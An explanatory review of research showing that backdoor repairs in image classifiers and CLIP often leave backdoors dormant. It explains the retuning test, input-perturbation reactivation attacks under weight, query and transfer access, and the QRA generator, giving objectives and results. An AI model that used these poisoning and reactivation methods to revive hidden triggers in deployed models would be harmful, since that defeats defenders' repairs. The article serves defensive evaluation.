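# Reactivation of backdoors that repair methods appeared to erase

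## What is a backdoor repair, and how is its success usually judged?

A backdoor is a rule, learned in training, that makes a neural network give an attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally, so ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor. A backdoor repair, also called purification or safety tuning, is any change to the trained network that aims to remove the rule while preserving the network's useful abilities.

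Repair matters because many people download a model or pay a third party to train one, and have no control over the training data. A defender in this position usually has the suspect model and a small set of clean examples, often 5% of the size of the original training set. That is too little data to train a good replacement, but it may be enough to repair the model.

### A poisoned image classifier

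CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Suppose an attacker can tamper with 5% of the training images, or 2,500. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this case with several triggers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. The simplest trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard in the lower right corner. The attacker stamps it on the 2,500 images and relabels them as class 0, aeroplanes. Each altered image is a poisoned example.

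Someone then trains a classifier, here a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer network with about 11 million adjustable weights), on the whole set. The checkerboard always appears with the label "aeroplane" in the training data, so the network can easily reduce its training error by relying on it. The trained model classifies ordinary photographs correctly, but it applies the label "aeroplane" to nearly any image with a checkerboard in the corner.

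The checkerboard attack is known as BadNets. Several others recur in the evidence, and they differ mainly in how visible the trigger is and whether the attacker changes labels:

- BadNets stamps a small visible patch on the image and changes the label.
- Blended mixes a faint pattern into the whole image; Min and colleagues used random noise at a strength of 0.1 in training and 0.2 in testing.
- SSBA (also ISSBA) hides a nearly invisible pattern that is different for every image.
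- WaNet bends the image very slightly, and its attacker normally controls the training process as well as the data.
- Refool adds a faint reflection, as if someone had taken the photograph through glass.
- SIG lays a wave-like stripe pattern over images and leaves their labels correct.
- Narcissus also leaves labels correct, and needs to poison only about 0.05% of the training set, or 25 CIFAR-10 images.

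SIG and Narcissus are clean-label attacks, which put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. A person checking the data therefore finds no mislabelled images, such as a frog marked "aeroplane". Min and colleagues also included an older clean-label attack, the label-consistent attack (LC).

### The two numbers

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images on which it gives the attacker's chosen label. In the checkerboard case the backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 94.0% and an ASR of 99.99%. A clean model, trained on the same data without poison, had 95.1% and 0.6%. (The second figure would be near 10% if the test included real aeroplanes, so the researchers evidently left those out.)

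A repair counts as successful when the attack success rate (ASR) falls close to the clean model's level and accuracy barely changes. Across four attacks (BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC), Min and colleagues' backdoored models had an average ASR of 99.1% and an average clean accuracy of 94.6%. A repair called BTI-DBF appeared to remove the backdoors, lowering the average ASR to 1.5% and the average clean accuracy to 92.6%.

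Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defences, combine the two changes into a single score, the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

A repair that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1. The BTI-DBF averages above give a score of about 0.98. In the benchmark's overview of results at 5% poisoning, most defences weakened the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy.

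The benchmark also records robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. This is a stricter test, because a model can stop giving the attacker's label and still be wrong. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) reports an example from a harder task, on which the backdoored model's clean accuracy was only 45.4%. The repair reduced the BadNets ASR from 99.98% to zero, with a DER of 97%. But the repaired model classified only 6.3% of triggered images correctly, compared with about 40% of ordinary ones, so the trigger still made it much less accurate.

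### How the main repairs work

Pruning deletes parts of the network. The best-known version is Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which Wu and Wang (2021) introduced in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*. They scaled each neuron's weights and bias slightly up or down, choosing the factors that most harmed the network's performance. Backdoored networks failed more easily than clean ones under this scaling, and tended to give the attacker's label even with no trigger in the image. Neurons that are very sensitive to the scaling are therefore suspected of carrying the backdoor. ANP gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, adjusts these values to keep the network accurate with and without the scaling, and removes neurons whose values fall below a threshold. The method needs little data because it learns only one mask value per neuron, and a ResNet-18 has only 4,810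 neurons. With 500 clean images, Wu and Wang cut the BadNets attack success rate (ASR) from 99.97% to 0.45%.

Fine-tuning continues the training on clean examples only, and is often weak on its own. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave a model with a Blended backdoor 100 further passes through a clean set of 5%, and the ASR fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. They argue that the backdoored model already fits clean images well, so the training signal is tiny and the weights barely move. Their method, FT-SAM, is designed to move the weights more. At each step it shifts them, within a limit, in the direction that most increases the error, computes the correction at the shifted point, and applies it to the original weights. Large weights get larger shifts, and neurons involved in the backdoor tend to have large weights.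 FT-SAM reduced the ASR of the same Blended backdoor to 4.9%.

Feature Shift Tuning (FST) targets the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) showed that plain fine-tuning fails when the attacker poisons few images. With 1% poisoned, it left the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets at 99.8%. At such low poisoning rates, the features of triggered and clean images are entangled. FST therefore resets the last layer to random values and retrains the whole network with an extra penalty, α⟨w, w_orig⟩, where w is the new set of last-layer weights, w_orig is the old set and α is the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the two sets point in more similar directions. Because this pushes the last layer away from its old weights, the features have to change too.

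In distillation, one network learns to imitate another. *Neural Attention Distillation* (NAD, 2021) first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean images to serve as the teacher. The defender then trains the original model to match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in an image the middle layers respond most strongly. This draws the original's response away from the trigger. The teacher is only a lightly repaired backdoored model, which presumably limits how much it can help. In the 2023 comparison by Zhu and colleagues, NAD left the ASR of the Blended attack at 55%.

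In trigger reconstruction, the defender tries to work out what the trigger was. Neural Cleanse, an early method, searches for a pattern that pushes images into one class, then retrains the model to classify images with that pattern correctly. The defender does not know the target class either, so these methods commonly repeat the search for every label, as *UNICORN* (2023) does. If the search finds nothing suspicious, there is no pattern to retrain on, which is probably why Neural Cleanse left the SSBA and WaNet models in the 2023 comparison unchanged, with ASRs of 97% and 99%.

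BTI-DBF is a later method of this type. It first splits the network's internal features into those that support the correct label and the rest, then trains a generator to make image changes that keep the first group stable and disturb the second. Fine-tuning on the generated images, with correct labels, then repairs the network. The split can fail because, as *BAN* (2024) points out, nothing stops the method from putting every feature in the first group. *REFINE* (2025) found that BTI-DBF recovers the BadNets patch well but produces something quite different from the real Blended trigger. Yet in 2024 experiments by Min and colleagues, BTI-DBF reduced the Blended ASR to 0.00%. A repair may therefore not need an accurate picture of the trigger to get a perfect score, but the set-ups are not identical, so this is only a hint.

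Adversarial unlearning skips the reconstruction. In I-BAU, from *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021), an inner search looks for the input change δ that most increases the model's error on clean images, and an outer step adjusts the weights θ to resist it:

min over θ, max over δ, of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y)

Here f is the network, x is a clean image and y is its correct label. A trigger is one of these damaging changes, so training against the worst of them should protect against it, whatever it looks like. The method works with as few as 100 clean images. SAU, the repair behind the 6.3% figure above, searches only for changes that fool the original backdoored model and the model under repair in the same way, on the assumption that these are the most likely to resemble the trigger.

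### Exact repair as a reference

All these methods work without the real trigger. Researchers planted the trigger themselves, so they can also test exact repair, which fine-tunes the backdoored model on images that carry the real trigger but have their correct labels. Min and colleagues put the trigger on 10% of their clean tuning images, kept the true labels, and trained for 20 passes. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method against ten attacks, which lowered the average ASR from 97.0% to 0.4% and clean accuracy from 90.3% to about 87.4%. Defenders rarely know the trigger, so exact repair is an idealised reference for judging the practical methods.

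The averages for the running case, again over BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC at 5% poisoning, are these:

| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1% | 0.7% |
| Backdoored | 94.6% | 99.1% |
| After ANP | 93.7% | 1.5% |
| After I-BAU | 93.1% | 2.9% |
| After FT-SAM | 93.1% | 3.0% |
| After FST | 94.0% | 0.7% |
| After BTI-DBF | 92.6% | 1.5% |
| After exact repair | 93.5% | 1.3% |

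The ANP row shows somewhat better results than a real defender could expect. Min and colleagues tried a range of pruning thresholds and reported the one with the best combination of low ASR and high accuracy. A real defender could not choose that way, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger, which the defender does not have.

Exact repair looks ordinary when judged by ASR and clean accuracy. FST beats it on both without any knowledge of the trigger, so if only these two measures mattered, knowing the exact trigger would give no advantage here.

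### What a low ASR leaves open

Sometimes the standard test, ASR, shows that a repair has failed. In the 2026 tests by Zhu and colleagues, the SIG backdoor kept an ASR of 99.6% after Neural Cleanse, 93.6% after I-BAU and 83.3% after BTI-DBF. Narcissus stayed at 97.5% after ANP and 99.7% after I-BAU. Zhu and colleagues attribute such failures to attacks whose features are hard to separate from those the network needs for its normal work.

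Repairs that pass the test are harder to judge. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, define the defender's goal as two conditions: the repaired model gives ordinary inputs their correct label, and it does not give triggered inputs the attacker's label. A clean model meets both conditions, but so could a model that retains most of the backdoor's mechanism. For instance, some of its neurons might still respond to the checkerboard, while the repair has weakened only their connection to the label "aeroplane". Both models would have an ASR near zero, so the test could not tell them apart.

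The test is also narrow, since it uses the original trigger at a fixed strength on a fixed set of images, with the weights frozen. It does not cover what happens if someone briefly retrains the repaired model on a few poisoned examples (the retuning test) or adds a small perturbation to the triggered images (input reactivation). Zhu, Liang and Wu argue that backdoors in repaired models are often dormant rather than gone, and Min and colleagues call the resulting safety superficial. The ASR does not show whether they are right, because a low value means only that the original trigger no longer works on the tested inputs, and the model may still retain what it learned from the 2,500 poisoned images.

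## How quickly does a repaired model relearn its backdoor?

If a repair completely removed a backdoor, the model should need as much training to relearn it as a model that never had it, but if the repair only disconnected the backdoor, a little training may be enough to reconnect it. Relearning speed could therefore distinguish between two models with the same low ASR.

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of relearning speed in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. They mainly argue that fine-tuning alone can remove backdoors if the learning rate (the size of each weight change) repeatedly rises to a high value and falls back. In a side experiment, they trained repaired CIFAR-10 models on freshly poisoned data with the old trigger. With BadNets and a poisoning rate of 10%, a repaired model returned to an ASR of 93.5% within two epochs (passes through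 the training data), while a clean model needed seven to reach a similar level. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the clean model took 15 epochs to reach 81.9%, while repaired models passed that level in three to six.

How quickly the backdoor returned also depended on the repair method. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the ASR after three epochs was 76.3% for a model repaired with Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for the poisoned examples in the training data and trains the model against them. It was only 2.3% for a model repaired with the fine-tuning method that Sha and colleagues propose.

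The clean model also eventually learned the backdoor, at least at the higher poisoning rates, so only the difference in speed is evidence. The 2024 version of the test uses so few poisoned examples that a clean model hardly learns the backdoor, making the difference between the two models clearer.

### The retuning test

Min and colleagues call their version the Retuning Attack. For the checkerboard backdoor in the running case, it goes as follows:

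1. Repair the backdoored ResNet-18, then record its ASR and clean accuracy.
2. Collect 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2% of the training set. Five carry the checkerboard and the label "aeroplane", and the other 995 are ordinary images with correct labels.
3. Train the repaired model on these 1,000 images for five epochs, at a learning rate of 0.01.
4. Measure the ASR and clean accuracy again.

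The ordinary images protect the model's accuracy, which would fall if it trained on poisoned images alone. There are five poisoned images for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC, each well below 1% of the 2,500 in the original training set. With BadNets, the model trains on a checkerboard image 25 times over five epochs, compared with 250,000 times over the 100 epochs of its original training.

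The test assumes that a clean model cannot learn a backdoor from so little data, so a repaired model that can must have retained part of the old backdoor. Min and colleagues chose the counts to make this assumption hold. They report that using ten BadNets images instead of five would have significantly raised a clean model's ASR. Because this margin is fairly narrow, a result means little without a clean model retuned in the same way for comparison.

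### What came back in 2024

Min and colleagues tested the five practical repairs in the running case's table (ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF), with exact repair and a clean model for comparison. They used four attacks and averaged every result over three runs. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), and the architectures were ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161.

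They did not run every combination. The two larger networks appear only with CIFAR-10, and so do ANP and I-BAU. LC is missing from the other two datasets because it did not reliably implant a backdoor there. On those datasets the retuning also used more poisoned images: 25 for BadNets, 10 for Blended and 35 for SSBA. (On CIFAR-100, 35 is slightly more than 1% of the original poisoned images.)

These are the results for the running case, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning:

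| Model | Average ASR before retuning | BadNets, after | Blended, after | SSBA, after | LC, after | Average ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Exact repair | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% | 87.3% |
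| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% | 92.1% |

Five checkerboard images were enough to restore the BadNets backdoor completely after every practical repair. The Blended result is perhaps more surprising, because the retuning set contained only one poisoned image. Retuning used that image five times and raised the attack success rate of the model repaired with I-BAU from 5.8% to 100%.

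ASR before retuning poorly predicted ASR afterward. FST had the lowest starting average of the five repairs, equal to the clean model's, but ended at 93.9%. FT-SAM had the highest starting average but ended below three of the others. Clean accuracy did not reveal the backdoor's return either. After ANP, clean accuracy rose slightly during retuning, from 93.7% to 94.1%, probably because the ordinary images in the retuning set repaired some of the damage from pruning.

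Across the settings with 5% or 10% poisoning, the ASR after retuning averaged about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST. The gains were slightly smaller, about 80 and 84 percentage points. Min and colleagues describe the 82% and 85% figures as the amount recovered, but their detailed results show that these are the levels reached.

Some individual results were much lower than the averages. On ResNet-50, the ASR of the BadNets backdoor recovered to only 17.9% after I-BAU, compared with 100% on ResNet-18. On DenseNet-161, LC reached 12.2% after FT-SAM and Blended reached 26.2% after BTI-DBF. On ResNet-18 with a poisoning rate of 1%, retuning after ANP raised the Blended backdoor's ASR only from 0.3% to 0.8%. The number of poisoned images in the retuning set was the same for all the CIFAR-10 models, so the difference must come from the network, the way it learned the backdoor or the way the repair changed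 it. Still, in most of the combinations of repair and attack tested, the model regained its backdoor after five epochs, often almost completely.

After exact repair, by contrast, retuning raised the average ASR only from 1.34% to 2.22% in the running case, and the average after retuning was at most 3.3% in every other setting. Exact repair started from the same backdoored models and had a similar ASR before retuning, so a repaired model can in principle resist retuning, although exact repair has its own limits. Min and colleagues also designed a practical defence, PAM, that performed nearly as well in their experiments.

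### The 2026 re-test

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 while evaluating their new defence, BI-BAU. They again used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but with ten attacks. Seven are familiar: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Refool, ISSBA, SIG and Narcissus. The input-aware attack (IAD) trains a generator to produce a different trigger for each image. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch keep the correct labels on some triggered images and use a weaker trigger in training than in the attack, which makes poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones by their representations inside the network.

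The repairs included BTI-DBF, ANP, SAU and another pruning method, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP). The average ASR rose sharply after all four:

| Repair | All ten attacks, before retuning | All ten attacks, after retuning | Attacks with ASR below 10% after repair | Those attacks, before retuning | Those attacks, after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 25.5% | 68.3% | 5 | 4.1% | 62.6% |
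| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% | 6 | 1.9% | 34.9% |
| RNP | 27.2% | 53.0% | 6 | 2.5% | 34.9% |
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 7 | 4.4% | 77.4% |

The averages over all ten attacks are hard to interpret because some repairs had already failed before anyone retuned the model. ANP and RNP, for example, had left Narcissus almost intact, so there was little to reactivate. BTI-DBF had left SIG largely intact, and retuning added less than ten points. Such cases raise the average after retuning without showing that a hidden backdoor came back.

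The right-hand columns count only the attacks whose ASR was below 10% after the repair, which is an arbitrary cut-off. SAU looks just as bad with the other attacks excluded, while ANP and RNP look much better. SAU had the lowest average ASR of the four before retuning and the highest afterwards. Similarly, FST had looked excellent in 2024 until the retuning.

The BTI-DBF average before retuning also calls for some caution because it includes an ASR of 82.6% for Blended, whereas the main comparison in the same paper gives 5.6% for the same repair and attack. The accuracy figures differ as well, so the two results probably come from separate runs.

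The evidence is clearer on Tiny-ImageNet, where BTI-DBF reduced the average ASR over the ten attacks to 2.4% and retuning raised it to 76.0%. Hardly any of that 76.0% can be due to an earlier failure of the repair. Results were more mixed on GTSRB, a German traffic sign dataset. With the VGG19 network, retuning raised the average ASR from 13.9% to 35.5% after BTI-DBF and from 9.3% to 45.6% after SAU, but the ASR for BadNets stayed below 1% after both repairs.

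Exact repair again did far better than these four methods on CIFAR-10, with an average of 10.0% after retuning, though most of that came from a single attack. BI-BAU did nearly as well, but PAM did much worse than in 2024.

### Why did ANP hold on BadNets?

One result in the 2026 re-test clearly contradicts the 2024 findings. After repair with ANP, the BadNets backdoor returned to only 3.6%, compared with 100% in 2024. WaNet returned to 6.9%, but it was not among the 2024 attacks, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

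The poisoning rate does not explain the different results. Zhu and colleagues used 10% in 2026, and while the main 2024 results from Min and colleagues are for 5%, they also ran the test at 10%. In that test, ANP reduced the BadNets ASR to 0.60%, the same value as in 2026, and retuning still raised it to 100%. The number of poisoned images does not explain the difference either, since both teams used five.

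The descriptions of the retuning data differ. The 2024 set equalled 2% of the training data and consisted almost entirely of ordinary images. Zhu and colleagues report using 0.02% ordinary images, which would be only ten. This may well be a slip for the fraction 0.02, meaning 2%, because they also state that they followed the original recipe. If they did use ten, the model would have gone through far fewer weight updates, which could make the test weaker. The test was still strong enough to bring back BadNets after SAU, raising the ASR from 3.0% to 96.9%.

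The damage done by pruning is a more promising explanation. ANP lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points in 2026, compared with 0.4 points in 2024 at the same poisoning rate. This suggests that the 2026 pruning removed more of the network, possibly including neurons that the lighter pruning had left in place. The backdoored models also differed before pruning. The 2026 model had trained for 200 epochs instead of 100, and its clean accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 93.7% in 2024.

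Heavier pruning is at most part of the explanation, though. RNP also kept the BadNets backdoor from returning, with an ASR of 1.7% after retuning, and it didn't reduce accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, ANP reduced accuracy by about three points, but the BadNets ASR still rose from 2.1% to 91.5% after retuning. On GTSRB, the ASR rose from 0.01% to 60.7% for BadNets and from zero to 99.8% for WaNet. Perhaps the BadNets backdoor in the 2026 CIFAR-10 model was in a few neurons that both pruning methods found, but that is a guess. The results on the other datasets make it unlikely that ANP removes BadNets reliably.

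### A diagnosis more than an attack

The retuning test requires the model's weights, the original trigger and the attacker's chosen label. Min and colleagues accept that changing the weights is not practical for a real attacker, and Sha and colleagues describe the attacker in their version of the test as very powerful. Someone with this much access does not need the old backdoor, because they could train a new one with any trigger they liked, even into a clean model. In the 2022 experiment at 10% poisoning, the leftover backdoor would have saved such an attacker five epochs of training.

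The test is closer to a real threat when a company fine-tunes a repaired model and an attacker slips a few poisoned images into the new data. The attacker then needs no access to the weights, and five poisoned images in 1,000 would be easy to overlook. Even then, the old backdoor may help the attacker only modestly, because ten BadNets images already have a marked effect on a clean model.

Researchers can meet these requirements because they planted the trigger and hold the weights, so they can use the test to compare repair methods on known backdoors. A defender with a suspect model from the internet cannot use it in the same way, because making the poisoned examples requires the trigger. The defender's only reassurance is then that the repair method did well in the laboratory, and the 2026 figures show how much such results can change with the dataset and the attack.

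Researchers are starting to consider fast recovery when they think about repair. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) lists it as a security consideration alongside measures such as ASR and clean accuracy. But the attacker Zhu and colleagues consider realistic can only send inputs to the repaired model and read its outputs. This attacker cannot retune the model, so they would have to bring the backdoor back by changing the inputs.

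## Can the backdoor return while the weights stay fixed?

With the weights fixed, an attacker can still change the trigger. In the running example, a slightly altered checkerboard might bring back the label "aeroplane" even though the original no longer does.

Two methods from 2024 search for such altered triggers. Zhu, Liang and Wu look for one small change that works on every triggered image. Min and colleagues train a small network to produce a different change for each image. They call their attack query-only, although preparing it takes much more than queries.

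### One change for every image

Zhu, Liang and Wu start with a repaired model, a set of images that carry the original trigger, and the attacker's label t. They look for a perturbation Δ, a pattern of small changes to pixel values, which they add to all of these images. The original trigger plus Δ is the new trigger. To find Δ, they minimise this quantity, summed over the triggered images:

−log p(t) − λ log(1 − p(k)), with the size of Δ at most ρ

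Here p(t) is the probability that the repaired model gives to the attacker's label, and p(k) is the highest probability it gives to any other label. The factor λ sets the weight of the second term, and was 1 in all the experiments. Suppose the attacker's label is "aeroplane", and the model gives a triggered image of a frog a 98% probability of being a frog and 1% of being an aeroplane. The term for the attacker's label is then 4.6, and the term for the rival label is 3.9. If a better Δ raises "aeroplane" to 90% and lowers "frog" to 5%, the terms fall to 0.11 and 0.05 respectively.

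The limit ρ keeps the perturbation small. In the main tests, no pixel value could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. The attack rarely did well under tighter limits, while its ASR approached 100% against every repair under looser ones. A large enough perturbation can presumably push almost any model towards almost any label, so success under a loose limit would be weak evidence that the old backdoor survived. Even at 0.05, the attack has some effect on clean models.

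Zhu, Liang and Wu fitted each perturbation to 1,000 triggered training images and measured the ASR on separate test images. Their main model was a PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned and repaired with 5% clean data. They used the BadNets, Blended, SSBA, WaNet, input-aware, LF and Trojan attacks. LF uses a smooth trigger without the fine-grained traces that many triggers leave in an image, and Trojan uses a patch designed to activate particular neurons.

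### Three levels of access

The attacker's goal is always the same, but the way to find Δ depends on what they can see.

An attacker who can read all the weights but not change them can calculate how each pixel of Δ affects the loss (the quantity above) and adjust all the pixels accordingly. Zhu, Liang and Wu treat this case as an upper bound on how much of the backdoor an attacker can recover.

An attacker who can only query the model sends it images and sees its score for each class. Zhu, Liang and Wu adapted an existing random search, Square Attack, for this case. It changes a random square of the perturbation, checks the scores, and keeps the change if the loss falls. They allowed up to 10,000 queries per image, so using 1,000 images could take ten million queries, which the model's owner might well notice. But in tests with the Blended backdoor, the number of images made little difference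 to the result, so an attacker might need far fewer.

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the attack without using the target model. They repair the backdoored model themselves in several ways and look for one perturbation that works on all the repaired copies. They then try it on the target, which someone else has repaired by a method the attacker may not know. Zhu, Liang and Wu tested this by fitting perturbations to three models, repaired with Neural Cleanse, NAD and I-BAU, and trying them on models repaired with FT-SAM, SAU and FST. They also did the reverse.

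These are the average ASRs on CIFAR-10 over the seven attacks. Before any repair, the average was 98.3%.

| Repair | After repair, original trigger | Weight access | Queries only | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% | 99.2% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% | 99.5% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% | 85.2% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% | n/a |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% | 80.6% |
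| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% | 70.3% |

(The transfer column for FT-SAM is empty because the published figures are identical, attack by attack, to those for I-BAU with weight access. This is almost certainly a copying error.)

When the attacker could read the weights, the ASR reached at least 85% in 41 of the 42 combinations of repair and attack. The exception was the input-aware backdoor after I-BAU, at 21.8%. Such an attacker can therefore nearly always find a small change to the input that makes the trigger work again.

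The query results are lower and more uneven. SAU resisted best, and FT-SAM did worst even though its ASR after repair was only 4.4%. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that FST's relatively low figure comes from its freshly initialised last layer, which cuts the connection between the backdoor's internal features and the attacker's label. If so, it cuts the connection only partly, since attacks with access to the weights brought the average ASR after FST back to 96.5%.

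As with the retuning results, some of the averages include repairs that had already failed. Neural Cleanse left four of the seven backdoors untouched. On the three it suppressed, the query attack raised the average ASR from 1.8% to 42.6%. NAD had largely failed on Blended, LF and SSBA, but on the other four the attack raised the average from 2.3% to 64.7%, a larger gain than the table shows for NAD overall.

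The query-based search sometimes weakened the trigger. After NAD, the Blended trigger worked on 47.6% of images by itself but on only 14.1% with the perturbation, and the success rate for LF fell from 75.5% to 17.0%. This is probably because the search begins by adding a pattern to the images and then accepts only improvements on that starting point, which may already be worse than the original trigger alone. An attacker would go back to the original trigger in these cases.

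### How far do the transfer results reach?

The transfer figures are surprisingly high, and for Neural Cleanse and NAD they are even higher than those for weight access. But Zhu, Liang and Wu used a different limit for transfer, restricting the perturbation's overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes) to 1, with no separate limit of 0.05 per pixel. A perturbation that changed every pixel value by 0.05 would have an overall size of about 2.8. The transfer perturbations were therefore smaller in total but could concentrate on a few pixels, and the attacker also had more triggered images to fit them to. These differences may explain why the input-aware backdoor after I-BAU reached 99.8% by transfer, although it strongly resisted the attack with weight access.

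Some transfers mostly failed. Blended reached only 24.1% after FST, SSBA 20.4% after I-BAU, and the input-aware attack 15.6% after SAU. An attacker who cannot check the result in advance would not know whether a transfer would work.

All the repaired models in this test also came from the same backdoored models. That fits an attacker who trained the backdoored model and published it, because they still have a copy. The experiment does not cover an attacker who only slipped poisoned images into someone else's training data. That attacker has no copy, and would have to train their own backdoored model and hope it was similar enough.

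The attack also worked on other datasets and on a second architecture, although mostly less well. For the main model on CIFAR-10, the average ASR over all attacks and repairs was 93.9% with weight access and 59.9% with queries. The corresponding averages were 71.0% and 40.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, 67.1% and 61.8% on GTSRB, and 85.2% and 51.0% with VGG19 on CIFAR-10.

### CLIP

Zhu, Liang and Wu also tried their method on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify images without further training by picking the class description that fits best. The researchers poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs so that triggered images would match captions about bananas. They then repaired the model either by fine-tuning it on clean pairs or by using CleanCLIP, which adds training on images alone and on text alone to weaken the false link between the trigger and the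 caption.

The attacker in this test did not know how the model would be used. They fitted the perturbation to the image-caption task, and the researchers then measured the ASR on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The averages over four attacks were these:

| Repair | After repair, original trigger | Weight access | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 56.8% | 92.1% | 91.7% |
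| CleanCLIP | 26.8% | 80.5% | 70.2% |

The average was 92.6% before repair, and neither repair had brought it close to zero. The CLIP results therefore show that a partly working backdoor can become much stronger, but not that an apparently erased one can return. BadNets was the hardest to restore after CleanCLIP, rising from 17.3% to 57.8% with access to the weights.

The SIG backdoor had an ASR of 77.7% before any repair, but the perturbed trigger reached 92.6% after fine-tuning and 87.0% after CleanCLIP. The perturbation must therefore have strengthened the attack beyond restoring what the repair had removed.

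### Answering with random noise

A defender who expects a query attack could add random noise to every input before classifying it. The noise makes the scores fluctuate, so it is harder for the attacker to tell whether a change to the perturbation helped. Zhu, Liang and Wu tested this defense on models repaired with FST, FT-SAM, I-BAU and SAU, apparently with the Blended backdoor.

Small amounts of noise had little effect. With FT-SAM, the ASR was 87.3% without noise and 90.9% with noise of 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Increasing the noise to 0.05 lowered the ASR to 74.6%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 92.1% at 0.01 to 70.1%. The other three repairs showed much the same pattern. At 0.05, their accuracy was 67% or 68% and their ASRs were still between 57% and 72%.

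In Zhu, Liang and Wu's experiments, attacks at the higher noise levels still succeeded on more than half of the triggered images, while the model made mistakes on almost a third of ordinary ones. They describe these attacks as failed and list noise as a limitation of their method, though their figures hardly support this. In their conference slides, they report that both the original and the reactivated trigger withstand random noise better than a general-purpose perturbation does, which may be why noise works so poorly as a defence.

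### Imitating a retuned model

Min and colleagues developed the Query-based Reactivation Attack (QRA) from the retuning test. Retuning shows which answers a repaired model would give after a small change to its weights. QRA tries to get the same answers from the unchanged model by altering its inputs.

Take a repaired model and a copy of it that someone has retuned on a few checkerboard images. The copy labels a plain frog as a frog and a frog with a checkerboard as an aeroplane, while the repaired model labels both as frogs. Min and colleagues train a generator g, a small network that takes an image x and returns a perturbation for it. They want the repaired model's output on the perturbed image to match the retuned copy's output on the unperturbed one:

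min over g of distance(retuned(x), repaired(x + ε·g(x)))

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The factor ε keeps the change in any pixel value within 16/255, slightly more than the 0.05 that Zhu, Liang and Wu allowed. The images x include 500 ordinary and 500 triggered ones, so the generator must also learn to work without changing the labels of ordinary images.

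With this objective alone, the perturbations fooled clean models as well as repaired ones. Min and colleagues therefore added a second term:

α · loss(exact(x + ε·g(x)), y)

Here exact is a model after exact repair, y is the image's correct label, and α is the weight of the term. The term penalises perturbations that make the exactly repaired model give the wrong label. The attack uses this model in place of a clean one, which an attacker may not have.

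The main test used the running case, with its four attacks and five practical repairs. QRA raised the ASR by 66.13 percentage points on average. Ordinary images perturbed by the same generator rarely received the attacker's label, so reactivation required both the trigger and the perturbation.

Min and colleagues also tested other poisoning rates and the two larger networks with BadNets and Blended, but left out the repairs whose ASR had stayed low after retuning. This is reasonable because a retuned copy without a working backdoor gives the generator nothing to imitate. The extra results therefore cover QRA only on repairs where retuning had already restored the backdoor, and are not an average over all repairs.

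### What does QRA need?

Min and colleagues present QRA as the practical alternative to retuning, on the grounds that it works "simply by querying" the repaired model. That is true once the generator exists, because the attacker then only has to perturb an image and submit it. Building the generator takes far more:

- The retuned copy has the repaired model's weights as its starting point, so the attacker must have those weights.
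- Retuning and training also take triggered images, so the attacker must know the trigger and its label.
- The second term involves an exactly repaired model, so the attacker also needs the original backdoored model.
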